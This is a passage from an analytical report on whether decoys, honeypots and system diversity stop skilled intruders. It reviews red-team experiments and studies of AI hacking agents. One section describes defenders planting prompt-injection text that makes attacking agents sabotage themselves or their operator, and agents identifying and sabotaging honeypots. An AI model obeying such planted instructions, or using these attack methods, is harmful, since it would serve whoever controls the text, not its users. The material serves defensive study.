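Adding decoys can also give an intruder more reason to check for them. Suppose using a working key gains the intruder 1, and using a fake one loses them 3 because it gives them away. If a quarter of the keys are fake, using an unchecked key is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average, so the intruder is barely willing to try. A perfect check that raises no alarm would let them avoid the fakes and raise the average gain to 0.75. If only 10% are fake, an unchecked key is already worth 0.6, and checking adds just 0.3. An intruder for whom checking takes effort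 worth 0.5 would therefore check in the first case but not in the second. Gans proves more generally that the incentive to check is strongest at the mix where an intruder is barely willing to act, which is often the mix the defender would like. In some conditions, easier checks reduce the number of decoys that intruders trigger without reducing attacks on real resources. A fall in alerts may then mean that intruders have become better at avoiding decoys.

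**A decoy's alarm may go unanswered.** Stoll's alarms called a pocket pager, and if the intruder appeared at four in the morning, Stoll was talking to the FBI two minutes later. Few organizations can respond that quickly. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) argues that decoys have remained optional through several waves of enthusiasm mainly because defenders have limited attention, and suggests adding them to projects that already have a team's attention. Someone has to be responsible for each alarm, know that the server in the alert is a decoy, and have permission to disconnect the machine that touched it. Otherwise, investigators will find the early warning in a log after the theft.

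**Staff and their software may set off a decoy.** A vulnerability scanner tries every address on the network, backup software copies every file it can reach, and employees open folders out of curiosity. Cheswick's gateway received about a dozen requests a day through a service that gives out information about users, and most were legitimate. He changed the service to answer general queries normally and raise an alarm only when someone asked about a bogus account. Teams can also set a decoy to ignore a known scanner, but an intruder who takes over the scanner can then probe the decoy unnoticed. Automatic responses can also be abused. Juels and Rivest's list of possible responses to a honeyword includes shutting down the entire system until all users have set new passwords, which would let an intruder cause an outage with a single login.

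**An intruder may use a honeypot to attack others.** A high-interaction honeypot is a working computer that a criminal partly controls. From the Jail, Berferd tried to get into about a hundred other sites. He failed each time, but only three sites noticed and called to complain. Stoll's team faced the same problem on real machines. While they watched, the intruder attacked about 450 computers and entered more than 30. They could disconnect him if he began deleting files, and they injected fake line noise when he seemed to be downloading something sensitive.

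A defender can block a honeypot's outgoing connections, but an intruder who notices may realize they are in a honeypot. Cheswick concluded that the Jail had not been worth the effort and was "never quite secure". He recommended using a throwaway computer with real security holes and a second machine on the same network to record the traffic. His own recording machine had its wire for sending data cut, so that it could not send anything that would reveal its presence.

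## Do decoys work against skilled human intruders?

The best evidence comes from three experiments in which researchers recorded people attacking a network. Most of the attackers were *red teamers*, professionals who break into an organization's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. They are probably the closest substitute for an APT that researchers can recruit. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who leads research on defensive deception at the US National Security Agency, worked on all three experiments, so they are not independent.

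### Four tests of one red team

The first experiment was a case study of an established team of three. Ferguson-Walter reports that the team attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart, with orders to map it and to find and copy anything of interest. The team members thought aloud so that the researchers could follow their reasoning.

In the first test, the team did not know that 19% of the machines were decoys. They aimed 83% of their exploits at the decoys, or about 21 times as many per decoy as per real machine. They had chosen the machines that looked weakest, those running the outdated Windows XP. When an exploit failed, they tended to blame their typing or their tools rather than the machine. Retries may have raised the decoys' share, since an exploit that has worked does not need repeating.

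Before the second test, the researchers told the red team about the decoys. The team grew more cautious and turned to Windows 7 machines instead, but was no better at avoiding decoys, which imitated both systems. For the third test, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time hunting for them, confidently identified some real machines as decoys, and never concluded that the network had none.

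For the fourth test, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to pick out than they had expected, but they now knew what set off an alarm. They avoided detection by returning to slower, older methods and by not sending packets (small units of data) across the network.

Ferguson-Walter counts this as a gain for the defender because slowing an intruder down leaves more time to find them, but this helps only if the defender has another way to do so. An APT that already spends months inside a network can probably accept the delay, and it may well be able to get a commercial product's manual. The fourth test is therefore the most relevant to APTs, but it was a single attempt by three people who had already faced these decoys twice. The case study also had no comparison group.

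### The Tularosa study

Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe the design of the second, much larger experiment in *The Tularosa Study*. They recruited more than 130 red teamers through US companies and gave each one a separate copy of a simulated company network with 25 real Windows machines and 25 real Linux machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost as real machines would but did nothing else, so every exploit against them failed.

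The red teamers worked alone for a full day. Their instructions were to act as an APT that already had a foothold in the network and to learn as much as possible about it. The researchers told some of them, "There may be deception on the network." The four groups differed in whether they faced decoys and whether they received this warning. A second day followed under changed conditions, but the published results mainly concern the first.

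*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 123 of its 139 participants, excluding most of the others because of data collection problems or a late start. The table gives some of the first day's results. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers deliberately left several machines vulnerable to it.

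| Result | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Intrusion alerts for EternalBlue, average per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Successful exploits each person reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| People who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

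Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. This was a fairly easy test, because a single packet triggered an alarm and a scan of the whole network would touch all 50 decoys. The first alarm came after an average of 21 minutes for participants without the warning and 12 minutes for those with it.

A company whose own scanners and backup software contact every address might prefer an alarm that sounds only when someone tries to log in to a decoy. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020), a dissertation on the same data, 33 of the 60 people who faced decoys tried to log in to one, so this alarm would have caught 55% of them during the day.

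Decoys also reduced the effort that went into real machines. People who faced decoys targeted 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for people who did not, and sent those machines 25% less data. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% pointed to a decoy, which is about what random choice would produce, since half the machines were decoys. These decoys absorbed effort because there were many of them, whereas the Windows XP decoys in the case study attracted more than their share. If five decoys among 105 machines drew attention only in proportion to their number, they would divert about 5% of commands.

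The evidence that decoys reduce theft is weaker. Valuable files left the network in 13 of 63 cases without decoys and 6 of 60 with them (p = 0.055). A difference this large would arise about one time in 18 if decoys had no effect. That narrowly misses the usual threshold of one in 20, although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call the result significant in their discussion.

Ferguson-Walter's 2022 summary is probably wrong that decoys reduced successful uses of EternalBlue by 65%. The counts in the 2021 paper come to 5.3 success messages per person without decoys and 3.4 with them, a fall of 35%, to 65% of the original level. The 2021 paper found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

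### What the warning added

The group with both decoys and a warning generally made the least progress. This is clearest in the table for EternalBlue, where that group's average was less than a quarter of the average for the group with neither. Only 25% of people with both tried to use an administrator's stolen credentials, compared with 53% of people with neither. People with both also aimed about twice as many attacks at decoys as those who faced decoys without a warning.

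The red teamers' reports suggest why. One who had received the warning wrote that it "really screwed with my head", because any machine might be a honeypot. This person was the only one to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys. Red teamers who faced decoys without a warning more often kept trying. Their screens showed nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as those of any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. In their view, the red teamers assumed the machines were real and looked for another reason their attacks failed.

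The evidence that the warning helps defenders is weaker than the evidence that the decoys do. People who were warned set off their first alarm sooner and triggered more minor alarms, but fewer of them tried to log in to a decoy. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take all three results as evidence that decoys still work on someone who knows about them. Fewer logins could equally mean that the warning helped people avoid decoys. The dissertation rejects this explanation because people who were warned misidentified more machines. That argument is reasonable, but the decoy interpretation is hard to refute if both more alarms and fewer alarms count as evidence for it.

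The researchers also made many comparisons and, for lack of space, left out those that were not significant. If nothing has any effect, about two in 40 comparisons will pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by luck. Several of the published results passed it only narrowly. For the stolen credentials, the paper prints p = 0.0034, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.034. Most of the decoy results point in the same direction, so luck is unlikely to explain them as a whole, but any single one could be a fluke.

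Warning participants when no decoys were present had no statistically significant effect, though some blamed their failures on traps that did not exist. One complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, and that the faults and oddities of a real one would give an intruder more to be suspicious of. Participants who received no warning also had some reason for suspicion, because the job description told everyone that the event would measure the effectiveness of defensive software.

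### Deception inside a real machine

The third experiment, *The Moonraker Study* by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception on machines that the intruder had already entered. The 59 participants were employees of a technology company who thought they were evaluating a training video on red teaming. After the video, each had two and a half hours to find a machine running industrial control software, copy a list of its active programs and send the list out of the network.

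For 29 of them, a program called Moonraker intercepted certain commands and interfered at every step except the last, sending the list out:

1. When someone listed the machines on the network, Moonraker added two decoys.
2. When someone connected to a decoy, it reported success although the connection had failed.
3. When someone first copied the necessary tool to a real machine, it substituted a different program under the same name.
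4. When someone scheduled the tool to run, it set the time five minutes late.
5. When someone copied the results back, it corrupted the file.

Of the 30 people whom Moonraker did not deceive, 63% completed the task. The paper's test statistics imply that roughly three in ten of the deceived group did. Deceived participants who finished took 106 minutes on average, excluding the built-in five-minute delay, compared with 76 minutes for undeceived participants who finished. Seven more people in the deceived group carried out the final step without meeting the task's requirements, and may have believed they had succeeded. When asked whether the system had tried to deceive them, only 41% of the deceived group thought it had.

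These effects are large, but 73% of the participants had no experience of red teaming, and Shade and colleagues conclude that future tests need experts. Their restrictions on tools matter even more. They told participants not to use PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, and disabled two other commands that Moonraker could not intercept. An APT could use any of these or bring its own software. A company would also have to keep the false replies from misleading its own administrators, who use many of the same commands.

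Shade and colleagues report that 67% of the relevant commands succeeded in the normal group and 55% in the deceived group, with p = 0.013. But the test statistic they print would give a p-value of about 0.17, which is not significant. The difference in completed tasks doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Would the results hold for a state intruder?

A state intruder has far more time than the red teamers in the Tularosa study. The study's main results come from one working day, whereas Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage is 122 days. Only 12% of the red teamers said their usual jobs lasted one or two days, and more than half said a week or longer. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that having so little time probably made many of them more aggressive. An intruder with months can watch which machines the staff use and leave the rest alone.

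Nobody was defending the network, either. According to the dissertation, blocking people would have cut the data short, and human defenders would have added hard-to-analyze differences between sessions. The red teamers could therefore attract attention without being stopped. Those who faced decoys without a warning set off about 12,000 decoy alarms each. The study measured whether alarms would sound, but not whether a security team would have responded in time. A spy who risked losing a foothold that took months to gain would presumably be more careful, which should mean fewer alarms but also slower progress, as in the fourth test of the case study.

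The red teamers' methods also differ from those of APTs. Each red teamer had a laptop with more than 600 standard security tools and could request other publicly available ones, but none could use the kind of private exploits that APTs develop. Much of their activity was scanning and exploitation, which decoys are well placed to catch. An intruder who *lives off the land*, using the victim's own software and valid passwords, may do little of either. A US official quoted in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) says that decoys make networks more resilient even against such intruders. That may be true of well-placed honeytokens, but the Tularosa study did not test them.

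The red teamers' skill is also open to question. On a scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), they rated themselves 2.9 on average at breaking into networks, despite having about four years' experience of it, and 3.4 at exploring networks. More than 70% said they typically worked in teams, but here each worked alone, without a colleague who might have noticed that something was wrong.

Finally, the decoys doubled the size of the network, so some of the delay came from having more machines to examine. Fifty well-patched ordinary computers might have slowed the red teamers too. The researchers considered keeping the total at 50 by replacing 25 real machines with decoys. They decided against it because they wanted to compare attacks on the same real machines in every group, and because companies normally add decoys to what they already have. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of adding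 50 decoys, but it leaves unclear how much of that effect came from deception and how much would remain with only a handful of decoys.

The decoys in the Tularosa study were also crude, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect more convincing ones to do better. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The detection result should hold for any intruder who scans a network broadly, however skilled. The delay is less certain to hold, and neither result is much evidence of how decoys would work against a patient intruder who has valid credentials and knows how the decoys work.

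### The British trials

The UK's NCSC has tried to gather evidence from working organizations. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, it initially had in mind tripwires and honeytokens for organizations in general, and honeypots for those with mature security teams. Its pilot involved 121 organizations and 14 suppliers, and ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* also reports ten product trials.

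Most of the participants thought deception was valuable. People who have installed a product know whether it was a nuisance, but if their decoys raise no alerts for a year, they can't tell whether the decoys failed or nobody broke in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC found that measures based on outcomes are "not always easy to generate" and need more development. The reported findings don't include a detection rate, time to detection or count of false alarms.

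The NCSC also found that organizations lacked impartial advice and real case studies, and that beginners struggled to navigate the market. It warned that poorly configured tools could miss threats or even give intruders a way in, so tools need constant adjustment.

The NCSC plans to deploy at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organizations' networks and 200,000 in cloud services, along with two million honeytokens. These figures don't measure how many intruders are caught, but deployment on this scale could eventually produce useful data. If real intruders used one honeytoken in 10,000 each year, there would be 200 cases a year, enough to compare types of token and placement. The NCSC could also hire red teams to attack participating organizations and record how many the organizations caught.

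In *Beyond the Perimeter*, a supplier that took part in the trials calls them "impartial, real-world validation" of deception. The NCSC may well be impartial, but it is still developing the outcome measures that validation would require.

CISA's decoy guidance grew out of discussions with the agency's own threat hunters and penetration testers, Starks reports. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, calls decoys a "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity" way to detect an intruder. Threat hunters and penetration testers are well placed to judge how well decoys work, but their judgment can't replace a count of how often decoys catch someone.

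### Real intrusions and the missing failures

Published incidents can show that decoys sometimes catch a real intruder, but not how often. Cheswick's fake mail flaw exposed Berferd, but Berferd doesn't seem to have been especially skilled, since he failed at every other site he tried from inside the Jail. The intruder at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory was more capable, but Stoll's team found him before they planted the fake files.

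More cases of this kind would not settle the question, because failures rarely become public. When a decoy catches an intruder, both the defender and the company that sold the decoy have reason to publicize it. An intruder who recognizes a decoy and avoids it leaves no trace on it. If investigators later discover the intrusion by other means, they have little reason to mention decoys that raised no alert.

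Suppose that 100 organizations with decoys suffer an intrusion, 80 by careless intruders and 20 by skilled ones. If decoys catch 60% of the careless intruders and 10% of the skilled ones, they catch 48 careless intruders and two skilled ones. If the 50 organizations that caught someone were the only ones to publish accounts, readers would see 50 successes, including two impressive ones against skilled intruders, and no failures. They would not learn that decoys had missed half of all the intruders, including 18 of the 20 skilled ones.

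Ferguson-Walter notes that there is little public evidence on how well individual commercial deception products work and no standard way to test them. Sellers have little incentive to correct this, because publishing test results might only hurt their sales, and customers do not demand such tests.

Comparing organizations that use decoys with those that don't would not show whether decoys work either. Zeltser observes that most of the market has not adopted deception, apart from cheap and easy installations and some organizations with mature security programs. If organizations with decoys found intruders sooner, their larger security teams might be the reason. A fair comparison would assign decoys at random among similar organizations, or among similar parts of one large network. Investigators could also record, for every intrusion, whether the victim had decoys and whether the intruder touched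 them.

### Should defenders admit to using decoys?

The NCSC says there is evidence that intruders become less confident when they know a company runs honeypots. This agrees with the Tularosa study and with the second and third tests of the case study. Defenders, however, have usually assumed that deception works only while it stays secret, and 90% of the organizations in the British trials preferred not to advertise their use of it.

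The effect of warning intruders about decoys depends on how much the defender reveals. In the Tularosa study, a single vague sentence of warning seems to have made people suspicious without helping them. In the fourth test of the case study, the red team read in the manual exactly what would set off an alarm, and avoided it. A defender who wants to advertise decoys should therefore say that the network has some, but keep the product, locations and triggers secret. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also expect detailed disclosure to make decoys less effective.

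Even a vague warning may be a drawback for a defender whose main aim is detection. Among people who faced decoys, half as many tried to log in to one if they had been warned. This might matter for a honeytoken, which raises an alarm only when someone uses it, but not for a decoy that raises one at the first packet. An intruder wary of every password may avoid the real ones, which protects the network, but may also avoid the fake ones and so remain undetected. The drop in the use of stolen credentials, from 53% to 25%, is consistent with such wariness, although people in the group with decoys and a warning made less progress and so may also have had fewer chances to find the credentials.

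Announcing decoys that do not exist requires almost no resources, and it wasted a lot of the red team's time in the third test, but the larger experiment showed no statistically significant benefit. A bluff also raises no alarms, so it can't replace real decoys for a defender who expects a patient intruder.

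## Do decoys work against AI agents that hack?

A language-model agent hacks in a loop. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program called the *harness* runs it, and the model uses the output to propose the next one. An ordinary attack script follows a fixed sequence, but *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can reinterpret what it finds, change tools and abandon a target that looks like a decoy. Real intruders already use such agents. ARTEX, an open-source framework that runs several attacking agents together, came out in July 2026. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), both criminals and spies were using it by late August, and some gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim.

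Some of these differences help the defender. In the earlier example of five decoys among 105 machines, an agent that quickly probed 50 machines at random would have a 96% chance of hitting at least one decoy, compared with 22% for five probes. An agent also reads whatever text it finds, so defenders can feed it false information. Other differences help the intruder. Some of the effects on human red teamers came from frustration and self-doubt, but software can keep retrying without getting frustrated. Its operator can also run many copies at once.

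### How often do agents touch decoys?

In an experiment in *Perry* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90% of its commands on decoys while trying to steal data from an emulated network. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed decoys and lures on six models and found much less contact. On average, these influenced fewer than four of every 20 steps. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model touched no decoys in two sessions. It found a real access key on a debugging page and copied the protected records within six requests.

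The position of the decoys probably explains part of the difference. Ghifiardi's decoys sat beside a working route to the data, so the agent had no need to explore. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a fake key in its place. Another small model used the key in 19 of 20 sessions, but its instructions specified where to look. An agent that has to find the bait itself might use it less often.

*Perry* also includes a scripted attacker that knew the network's layout. It took all the data before touching any decoy, and the decoys delayed it by only 2.5% on average. The decoys delayed another script, which imitated the Equifax data breach, by 49%. An APT that has studied its target may behave more like the first script.

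Defenders can also build decoys while the agent explores. In Wang and colleagues' system, a small language model invents files and passwords when an agent looks for them, and ordinary software keeps the details consistent. In tests with four attacking models and 15 web applications, 49.9% of the agents' commands went to decoys. No agent exploited a real application in any of the 60 pairings, even with three attempts at each. However, the real applications stayed reachable throughout, so their safety depended on the agents continuing to pursue the decoys.

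### Do decoys prevent break-ins?

The table gives the number of successful attacks in three of these experiments, leaving out invalid runs.

| Experiment | AI attacker | No defense | Ordinary fix, no decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perry* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 | No test | 0 of 30 |
| Ghifiardi | Qwen 3.5, a small version | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Roh and colleagues, first set of applications | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | No test | 5 of 40 |
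| Roh and colleagues, first set of applications | ARTEX | 20 of 38 | No test | 0 of 31 |
| Roh and colleagues, new applications | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | No test | 0 of 20 |

The *Perry* result is weak evidence that decoys prevent attacks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely succeeded even without them. If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall among the ten trials without decoys about 6% of the time. Ghifiardi's experiment is the only one of the three that compares decoys with an ordinary repair, and all of the prevention in it came from the repair. The fake key added detection, which the repair alone could not provide.

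Roh and colleagues report the largest reductions. Their defense works in three steps:

1. Before any attack, two AI agents read the application's source code, predict where an intruder will strike, and design fake pages and credentials.
2. A program called a router watches each visitor. It marks someone as an attacker if they open a fake page, use a fake credential or attack one of the predicted weak points.
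3. The router then sends all of that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contains a false secret.

The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. Many of ARTEX's attacks then succeeded, but only against the copy. The defense could protect an application with an unpatched flaw, because the defending agents worked without knowing which flaw the attacker would use. Their predictions included the vulnerable part of the code in only 22 of 39 plans for the first set of applications. Where they missed it and ARTEX had succeeded without the defense, another trap or predicted weak point still exposed the attacker in time.

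It is unclear how much of this success came from deception. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the router identified the agent by its attack on a predicted weak point, which a filter without decoys could also have detected. Fake pages and other decoys exposed the agent in the other 23. Roh and colleagues did not test a router that only blocked the attackers it identified. Their tests also did not require the router to determine which requests came from the same visitor. In a real deployment, an agent that changed its address could be treated as a new visitor.

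### Can agents recognize decoys?

AI agents recognize decoys much better when told what to look for. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built an AI attacker that reasons about deception. According to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), it correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues and in 19% without them. Cordeiro and colleagues also looked for flaws in the honeypot software and gave the agent the means to exploit them, and it sabotaged the honeypots in 67% of attempts.

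Telling attackers to be generally suspicious seems to help less. Roh and colleagues told all their attackers to be skeptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those 30, ARTEX called another item a decoy in the same report. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, so this weakness may depend on the model or the harness.

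This matches the human case study, in which the product's manual helped the red team far more than a simple warning did. A state intruder can study open-source honeypots in advance and give every copy of its agent the same notes, so a widely used decoy is unlikely to fool such an agent for long.

### Planting text for the agent to read

A language model may follow instructions in the text it reads. Attackers exploit this weakness to hijack AI assistants, a technique known as *prompt injection*, and defenders can use it against attacking agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, planted instructions in a honeypot to reveal which visitors were AI agents. They also measured response times, and their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. Most of the ordinary bots visiting the honeypot were just as fast,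 so speed can help to rule out a human but cannot distinguish an AI agent from a simple script. A reply that follows the planted instructions does distinguish them, because a script does not interpret text.

Planted text can also disrupt an attack. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system of deliberately vulnerable decoy services. When Mantis detects an automated attack, it adds instructions to its replies that lead the agent to disrupt its own work or compromise its operator's machine. Mantis was over 95% effective in the paper's tests. Few organizations could use it to compromise the operator's machine, since that amounts to hacking back.

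The 95% figure dates from 2024, and developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. The later *Say Shibboleth* therefore does not rely on such instructions. Its fake services require the agent to write something, such as a record of a software change, before they release credentials. The method used the wording and other details of the exchange to identify the right model among 15 candidates with about 90% accuracy on average. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify them. Identifying the model could help investigators link attacks that use the same software, but many unrelated groups may use the same model.

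### Catching stolen documents at the AI service

Raz and colleagues propose a filter that looks for hidden marks in text, which an intruder may set off by uploading stolen documents to a commercial AI service. Their most robust marking method encodes an identifier in the choice of words. The filter can exactly reverse the invisible characters and look-alike letters added on top.

Adding look-alike spaces as an extra layer of marking made detection worse when an intruder removed every unusual character. The substituted spaces disappeared and the words ran together. Because the decoder needs the original text character for character, recovery fell from 97% to 0%. An intruder can also defeat all the marks by having an AI model paraphrase the document, but the model must first read the marked text. If the model runs on a service with a filter, the paraphrasing request could raise the alarm.

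Raz and colleagues also tested the marks against ransomware that used a language model to write its code at each stage. The test used 288 files, including two marked documents, called canaries. Without the filter, the malware selected ten valuable-looking files, encrypted its targets and wrote a ransom note in about three minutes. In two other runs, each with a different marking method, the filter detected a canary after 63 and 113 seconds and cut off the malware's access to the model, and the malware encrypted nothing.

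The researchers ran each setup only once, and the conditions favored the defense. Some canaries had tempting names, such as one that suggested the file held the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. Ten files chosen at random would have included a canary only about 7% of the time. The researchers also sent all the malware's requests through their own filter, which a real intruder could avoid.

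### What the Zero Energy result adds

AI attackers stronger than those in the decoy experiments now exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

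The result does not show whether decoys would have caught either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, so nobody would have answered an alarm. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But the result still makes it unwise to rely on decoys alone. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and the models still found real weaknesses in it. An agent that finds a weakness early may never need to touch a decoy, as in Ghifiardi's first test.

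Delaying an attacker also helps less when attacks are this cheap. If decoys absorbed half of GPT-6.2 Astra's commands and it still succeeded, the median attack would take about 31 hours and cost about $335, a trivial expense for a state. The extra 15 hours would help only if defenders were already responding to an alarm. If an alarm went off on Friday evening and nobody checked it until Monday, a typical attack would already be over.

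Automatic responses can be much faster. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, the system blocked an attacker within about 0.3 seconds of a honeypot login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But when several agents attacked together, blocking one left the others free to continue. A defender who catches one agent should look for others working with it.

### Cheaper decoys and more false alarms

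AI also lowers the cost of making decoys. Bridges and Mitchell (2025) explain in their survey, *SoK*, that language models seemed to offer convincing honeypots without the risks of a real system, but they also identify signs of a honeypot that simulation cannot hide. Roh and colleagues' AI planners designed decoys for a web application in 7 to 16 minutes, typically for $2.00 to $2.40. At that rate, plans for 100 applications would cost about $200 to $240, though running an isolated copy of each would cost more. Using another model to add decoys during an attack brought no statistically significant improvement.

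Decoys may become less reliable as alarms as more AI agents do ordinary work. In Ghifiardi's tests, one legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the fake one from the debugging page, used it and lost its access. In the earlier example, one decoy alarm in 11 was real. If the organization's own AI agents also touched the decoy once a month, only one in 71 would be real. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating contact with a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in a way that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in these tests.

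## Does running different systems stop one exploit from working everywhere?

Running different systems usually forces an intruder to prepare a separate attack for each kind. Whether this makes an organization safer depends on whether the intruder needs to break into every kind or only one.

### The monoculture debate

Security researchers borrowed the word *monoculture* from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. They pointed out that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers protect an organization from random faults, such as a broken disk, but not from an attack that works equally well on the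 spares. Geer and colleagues argued that an organization needs more than one kind of computer to protect against such an attack.

In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer (2005) estimated the risk for a single company. If each of y employees has a probability x of letting in an infection, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − x)ʸ. In a company with 5,000 computers, that chance reaches 50% when x is about 1 in 7,200. Geer assumed that an infection would then spread to every machine.

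Now suppose that the company splits its computers evenly between two operating systems, that no malware works on both, and that x stays the same. Each half has about a 29% chance of infection. Diversity leaves the chance that at least one half is infected at 50%, but lowers the chance of losing both to 0.293², or about 9%.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later criticized its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, patches and settings. He also argued that diversity requires money and expertise, and that two operating systems are little better than one. He compared them with South American potatoes, which are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties.

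The Storm worm is weak evidence about advanced persistent threats (APTs). Accidental differences between computers can stop a worm that attacks them all the same way, but an APT studies one network and adapts to it. Schneier's remark about two systems also seems too pessimistic for an organization that can keep working with half its computers.

The US Air Force faced the question in 2007, when it planned to give its staff nearly identical desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop that he and Ken Birman held for it. They separated three kinds of attack:

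- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how administrators or users set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and copy it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the access that machines on the same network give one another. Diversity can make these worse, because the intruder can choose the weakest machine and continue from there.

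They advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops because they believed configuration mistakes were the most common weakness. They also advised adding automatic variation to defend against technology attacks. They had no data on how common each kind of attack was. Birman and Schneider (2009) repeated the same advice for organizations in general in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

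### Ways to make systems differ

An organization can buy different products for the same job, such as two operating systems or two brands of firewall. It can also buy from different suppliers, which protects it if one supplier ships a bad update or an intruder tampers with that supplier's software. Different products can still share a supplier, because one company may sell both or two companies may build on the same free software library.

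*Synthetic diversity* comes from automatic changes to a single product, such as address space layout randomization, which picks a new memory layout each time a program starts. Randomized compilation rearranges the program's machine code, so two customers can receive different copies that do the same job. Both techniques can defeat exploits that rely on a particular memory layout or arrangement of code. Neither helps if the program's logic is wrong, for instance if it fails to check a password, because every copy will have the same mistake.

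A system can also change over time, as in moving target defense, where the defender changes network addresses or shifts work between machines.

### Does the intruder need every system, or just one?

Suppose an organization runs three different systems, and an intruder has an independent 0.1 probability of breaking into each. The intruder's chance of success depends on their goal.

| What the intruder wants | Systems needed | Probability of success |
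|---|---|---|
| To stop a service that any one of the three can provide | All three | 0.1³ = 0.001 |
| To pass off a false answer when the defender accepts the majority's answer | Any two | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 |
| To steal a secret that all three hold | Any one | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

With a single system, all three probabilities would be 0.1. Diversity therefore makes an intruder 100 times less likely to stop the service and about 3.6 times less likely to get a false answer accepted, but 2.7 times more likely to steal the secret. It protects availability and integrity but weakens confidentiality. If the three systems were identical, an intruder with one working exploit could still steal the secret, but the extra copies would not give them new flaws to try.

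The independence assumption matters most where the intruder must compromise all three systems. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that all three share, the intruder's chance of stopping the service rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Separately written programs tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Diversity can protect a secret when the defender layers different products. Ross and Pillitteri give the example of running one company's virtual private network (an encrypted connection) inside another's. An intruder has to break both to read the traffic. If the probability of breaking each is 0.1, the probability of breaking both is 0.01. But the connection fails if either one stops working.

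Another option is to split the data, which Ross and Pillitteri call *fragmentation*. If each of three systems holds a third of a customer database, an intruder needs to breach all three to steal the whole database. This makes a complete theft less likely, but it raises the chance of losing at least a third of the data to 27.1%. The average share stolen is still 10%, the same as with one system.

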